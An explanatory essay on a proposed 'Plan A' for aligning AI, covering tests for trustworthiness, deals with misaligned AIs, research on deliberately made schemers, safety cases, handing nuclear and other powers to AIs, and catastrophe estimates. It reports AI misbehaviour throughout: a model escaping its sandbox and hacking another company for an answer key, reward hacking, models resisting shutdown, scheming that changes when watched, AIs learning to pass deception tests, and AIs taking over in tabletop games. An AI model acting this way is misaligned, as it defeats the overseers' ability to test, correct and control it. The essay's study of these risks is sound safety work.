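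Ordinary testing can't settle whether an AI deserves more trust, because a misaligned AI might behave well until it no longer had to. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Researchers can make sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, which is Carlsmith's first step, but they also need to know what it would do on dangerous ones. Testing this directly could cause the catastrophe they want to prevent.

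Even an honest AI might be bad at this work. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AIs to be worst at tasks that are hard to check, which include much of conceptual alignment work. They note that AIs are quite good at producing bad philosophy that looks valid. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers could make it better at this.

### From useful work to provable designs

Some of the early work is repairing faulty training exercises. Companies train AIs on large collections of coding exercises, and Kokotajlo says that some of these are probably impossible to solve as intended, so an AI can earn its reward only by cheating. Removing them all isn't the top priority for companies in a race. Imperfect AIs could help find and repair the faulty exercises, since people can check the repairs fairly easily.

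The scenario also has people making deals with misaligned AIs. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, suggests that a company could donate to causes an AI favours if the AI revealed its misalignment or contributed better auditing techniques. The AI would have good reason to doubt the offer, because the company controls what the AI sees and could fake a signed contract or a foundation's website. *Plan A by AI 2040* asks why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word, or whether they have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything. Deals may be worth attempting, but the rest of the path shouldn't depend on them.

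Researchers would meanwhile create misaligned AIs on purpose, under tight controls, to learn how misalignment develops and what removes it. The simplest way is to train an AI to act as a schemer might, though real schemers may be very different. Researchers could instead set up training so that scheming is likely to develop by itself, and then try to detect it.

They can also study harmless behaviour that resembles scheming in structure. In one experiment cited in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, an AI expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that the user was a conservative. A schemer would likewise behave differently depending on who it thought was watching. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that half the value of such research will come from AIs that scheme naturally (including those produced by rigged training), a third from structural analogies like this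 one, and a sixth from AIs trained to imitate schemers.

If this goes well, researchers develop what Kokotajlo calls "non-robustly virtuous" AIs. These have a very strong aversion to lying, and researchers who examine their internal workings find no secret plans. A textbook explains which part of training taught the AI the concept of honesty and which later part taught it to use that concept when choosing what to do. Kokotajlo thinks researchers could get this far in a couple of years, given a huge investment and permission to go slowly.

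The AIs also have to be good at the research. Greenblatt and Larsen would test them on questions whose answers people know but the AIs don't. For example, researchers could give an AI only the knowledge available in 2005, ask it for ideas about AI strategy, and judge those ideas with hindsight. They could also see whether an AI rediscovers unpublished safety research. Researchers would leave some kinds of test out of training to find out whether good performance carries over to them.

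An AI that is virtuous, but not robustly so, could still behave badly in a situation nobody had tested, or make a mistake when designing its successor. The trusted AIs would therefore look for designs that people can fully understand or prove things about. Alexander hopes for a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Kokotajlo thinks such a solution probably exists but admits that it may not.

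A proof would cover only the property that researchers wrote down. An AI proven never to make a false statement could still mislead people with true ones. Someone would have to judge whether the mathematical definition of honesty matched what people mean by the word, and AI help is least reliable on conceptual questions of this sort.

### Where alignment stood in 2026

Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its isolated environment during a test. It then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answer key. Faulty exercises could teach this kind of cheating. Kokotajlo expects far more ambitious failures from AIs whose goals are longer-term than a better test score.

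Alongside the interview, 80,000 Hours lists other research that bears on the plan. METR reported that recent frontier models were reward hacking, or earning rewards by cheating. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some leading models resist shutdown when they have unfinished tasks. Betley and colleagues found that a language model's own values silently shape its answers. That last result is a particular problem for Plan A, because people would be asking AIs which alignment methods to trust.

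Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring models' written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Plan A would help preserve that opportunity.

The first half of the research path had therefore begun by 2026. AIs were doing useful work despite their faults, and researchers were studying artificial examples of misalignment. The second half needs tools that may not be ready in time if AI development stays on its present course. In the middling future that Greenblatt and Larsen plan for, interpretability has made little progress by the time AIs automate AI research, and researchers still decode neuralese poorly.

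Plan A uses much the same methods as Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap but has far more time for them. Greenblatt and Larsen write that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome under Plan C. They are much more hopeful about Plan A, mainly because they think extra years would make these methods work. If the methods have a flaw that nobody can detect, the extra years might not help.

### What would justify each step

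People lose some of their ability to correct a mistake at each step, so each one needs stronger evidence than the last.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use imperfect AIs for research | Containment and monitoring work, and people can check the results | The AIs are more capable than they appeared |
| Trust AIs to lead alignment research | They do well on unfamiliar tests, and researchers can explain where their honesty came from | The AIs recognise tests, or the methods work only on artificial examples |
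| Give AIs final say over some state powers | Several independent kinds of evidence agree, and the AIs have a long record of good conduct | The AIs have never before held power that people couldn't overrule |
| Build superintelligence | An alignment method demonstrably works for AIs far smarter than those checking it | Neither people nor expert AIs can see the flaw |

Good test results can be weaker evidence than they seem. If testers see no lies in 10,000 trials, they can be 95% confident only that the AI lies less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a billion AIs each making one important decision a day could still lie 300,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the AIs behave the same way outside the tests, which a scheming AI would not.

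### How a flawed safety case could pass

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal checkpoints at which developers must make a positive case for safety before they start the next stage. It also recommends that technical staff, as well as leaders, be able to trigger an emergency pause. Plan A's regulators would face similar decisions, and Kokotajlo's greatest concern about the plan is that they will mistakenly approve a dangerous AI. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, when they have had the least time to learn.

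A developer could produce a flawed case without lying. Suppose an AI fails a test for deception, and the company retrains it until it passes. The AI may have become more honest or may have learned to recognise the test. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that training against misbehaviour can teach an AI to avoid getting caught. Total research transparency would help because outsiders could see the earlier failures as well as the final pass.

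The argument might also be too difficult for anyone to judge. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 earns its company's trust and uses it to deploy a successor, Agent-5. A commenter on thezvi's post imagines Agent-4 producing a design for Agent-5 as hard to follow as the work of the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki, whose claimed proof of a famous conjecture baffled most experts. The design comes with an explanation of why Agent-5 is aligned. Regulators could ask other AIs to check it, but would then have to decide whether to trust those AIs.

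Some of the failures Plan A describes have more to do with people than with the technology, such as regulators deferring too much to the companies, or officials underestimating a risk because they want to believe in their own success. Kokotajlo hopes that rival companies will expose bad arguments, much as opposing lawyers do in court. But a higher capability limit would benefit the rivals too, so they might keep their doubts to themselves.

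Progress in alignment research could make a bad decision more likely. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who favours AI, several years into the deal. The research has gone well, and some American companies announce that they see a safe way to build superintelligence. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies by destroying the data centres. The United States goes ahead, and the safety case turns out to be wrong. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race, because the world would have had several more years to learn about AI.

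### What the AIs would control

Around 2040, when people are very certain that the expert AIs are aligned, governments hand over to them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", the powers whose misuse could cause a catastrophe, such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. If somebody attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

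Alexander expects that by then the main dangers will come from people who might start a nuclear war or break the deal. Giving trusted AIs the final say is supposed to remove those dangers.

A senseless order during a coup is an easy case. It would be harder if a president sincerely believed that an attack was under way and the AI thought the radar was wrong. The AI's reading of the facts would then decide whether the country fired its missiles, so the AI would have to be right as well as well-intentioned.

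It is also unclear who could correct such an AI. Greenblatt and Larsen's best guess is that AIs should follow instructions that come through the proper channel, such as a political institution, and should never resist human attempts to modify them. But a president planning a coup could have the AI retrained before giving the order. To prevent this, the AI would have to let some people modify it and refuse others. A government could require the legislature and the courts to approve any change, but fixing an AI that had gone wrong would then take longer.

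People would have to choose the AIs' values too. Alexander describes years of research and debate over whether AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. He expects that each country will probably either give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs will then bargain over any conflicts.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* asks what would stop religious believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful to a doctrine. The commenter expects the practice to spread as people imitate each other and compete to show their loyalty. Whole communities might lose the ability to change their minds, even though the AIs would be doing exactly what their users asked.

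Replying to a related concern, one author said that AIs might be wise enough to solve such problems, but that making them so "may be very difficult". He wished the team had thought about this more carefully. His main hope is that many people will have years to work on it with roughly human-level AIs.

Greenblatt and Larsen use "handoff" in a broader sense, to mean the point at which AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors and make the strategic decisions. They want the first of these AIs to be so aligned, wise and competent that it makes its successors better in all three respects. Without that improvement, small risks add up over generations. If each new generation had a 98% chance of staying aligned, the chance that all of the first ten did so would be only 82% (0.98^10).

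Another option in the roadmap is to put computer copies of human brains in charge, so that people wouldn't have to trust an AI's judgement on questions they can't check. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years with powerful AIs and an enormous effort. It looks almost hopeless under Plan C but might barely fit into Plan A's second pause.

### Ngo's slower handoff

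According to thezvi, Ngo and the AI Futures Project would prefer a slower handoff. That could mean waiting longer before giving AIs any final authority, or transferring powers one at a time.

Transferring powers one at a time would give people more evidence, though the evidence would be weakest for the most dangerous powers. An AI that managed part of the electricity grid would make thousands of decisions a day that people could review. An AI in charge of nuclear weapons might go decades without facing a real decision about whether to launch.

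Greenblatt and Larsen think that letting responsibilities drift gradually to AIs would probably be riskier than a clear, well-planned handoff. They are writing about companies in a race, where people might lose control because they can't keep up. A government with more time could transfer powers slowly and still make each transfer a deliberate decision. It could start with powers it can take back and review the results before going further.

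### Why superintelligence could wait

An AI could be trustworthy enough to guard nuclear weapons and still not know how to align a superintelligence. By 2040, people would have worked with expert-level AIs for years and could follow at least some of their reasoning, but they would have no experience with a superintelligence. Alexander therefore wants an alignment method that will provably work on a superintelligence before anyone builds one, which is a higher standard than he sets for the handoff.

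Findings about expert-level AIs could soon be out of date. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that machines have usually spent little time at human level once they reached it. In the board game Go, AI went in a single year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. If AIs improved that quickly in general, most of the evidence about their behaviour would come from systems much weaker than the latest ones.

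Alexander is willing to wait until 2100 because he thinks the handoff would remove most of the pressure to hurry. But it would do so only if every country that could restart the race took part. A nuclear-armed state that kept its weapons under human control could still start a war, and a covert project could keep working. According to a passage from the scenario quoted in the comments on thezvi's post, such a project has around a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. The danger would presumably grow over another sixty years unless the trusted AIs could find the project.

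### Whether people and AIs would agree on wrong answers

In comments that thezvi quotes, Soares says he suspects that the honest answer on alignment is to back off, because no methods like today's can safely produce superintelligence. He expects people working with AIs to reach wrong answers instead and push on without listening.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises give some evidence that people might not listen to AIs' warnings. In one exercise, AIs at several companies told everyone that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives ordered the AIs to go faster because they feared losing to rivals. Plan A is meant to remove that fear, though voters and investors might still be impatient.

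The project has also run about ten exercises that began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though Kokotajlo recalls that roughly two went badly in a similar way. In one recent game, governments limited compute without making research transparent, and after several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games with volunteers aren't enough to estimate a probability, but they show that governments could gain years through a deal and still make little progress on alignment.

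Kokotajlo says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail before it produces any trustworthy expert AIs, because humans will have approved designs that only seem aligned. Bensinger, Soares and their colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Plan A also aims to replace those methods before superintelligence is built. The two sides disagree about whether AIs built with something like today's methods can be honest and capable enough to find the replacement.

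Having a billion AIs may help less than it seems, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A million copies approving a proof may be little better evidence than one copy approving it. AIs from different companies would give more independent opinions, but total research transparency lets companies copy one another's training methods, which could make their AIs more alike.

How much researchers could trust the AIs' endorsement of a method would also depend on how often the AIs rejected methods that don't work. Suppose a proposed method has an even chance of working, and the AIs endorse 95% of the methods that work but also 40% of those that don't. Their endorsement then raises the chance that the method works from 50% to only about 70%. If they endorsed only 1% of the methods that don't work, the chance would rise to about 99%. Researchers could estimate these error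 rates by giving the AIs methods with known flaws, but the flaw that mattered might be one that no human had thought of.

### The 15% estimate

Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, though he says other people have different estimates. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. One bullet in six chambers gives a similar risk, about 17%.

The 15% figure looks low beside the authors' 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired. Kokotajlo worries more about dangerous approvals by regulators than about breakdown. If breakdowns therefore account for less than half of the 15%, they contribute under 7.5 percentage points, so fewer than about one breakdown in six can end in catastrophe (7.5 ÷ 48 ≈ 16%). Yet he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current race conditions, and he expects that a collapsed deal would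 probably restart the race.

The two estimates can still be consistent. A damaged deal might still restrain companies, a race that began in 2038 would benefit from years of alignment research, and governments might destroy the extra chips as planned. But if only half of the breakdowns restarted the race, and half of those races ended in catastrophe, breakdowns alone would contribute 12 percentage points, leaving only 3 for the regulators' mistakes that worry Kokotajlo most.

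Kokotajlo thinks a 25% risk would still be much better than the race, so his case for Plan A doesn't depend on the exact figure. The 15% estimate assumes that governments adopt the plan, so it isn't his overall forecast. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether people would solve alignment given enough time, he said they probably would if they carried out Plan A really well, but his overall view was that they would not solve it in time.
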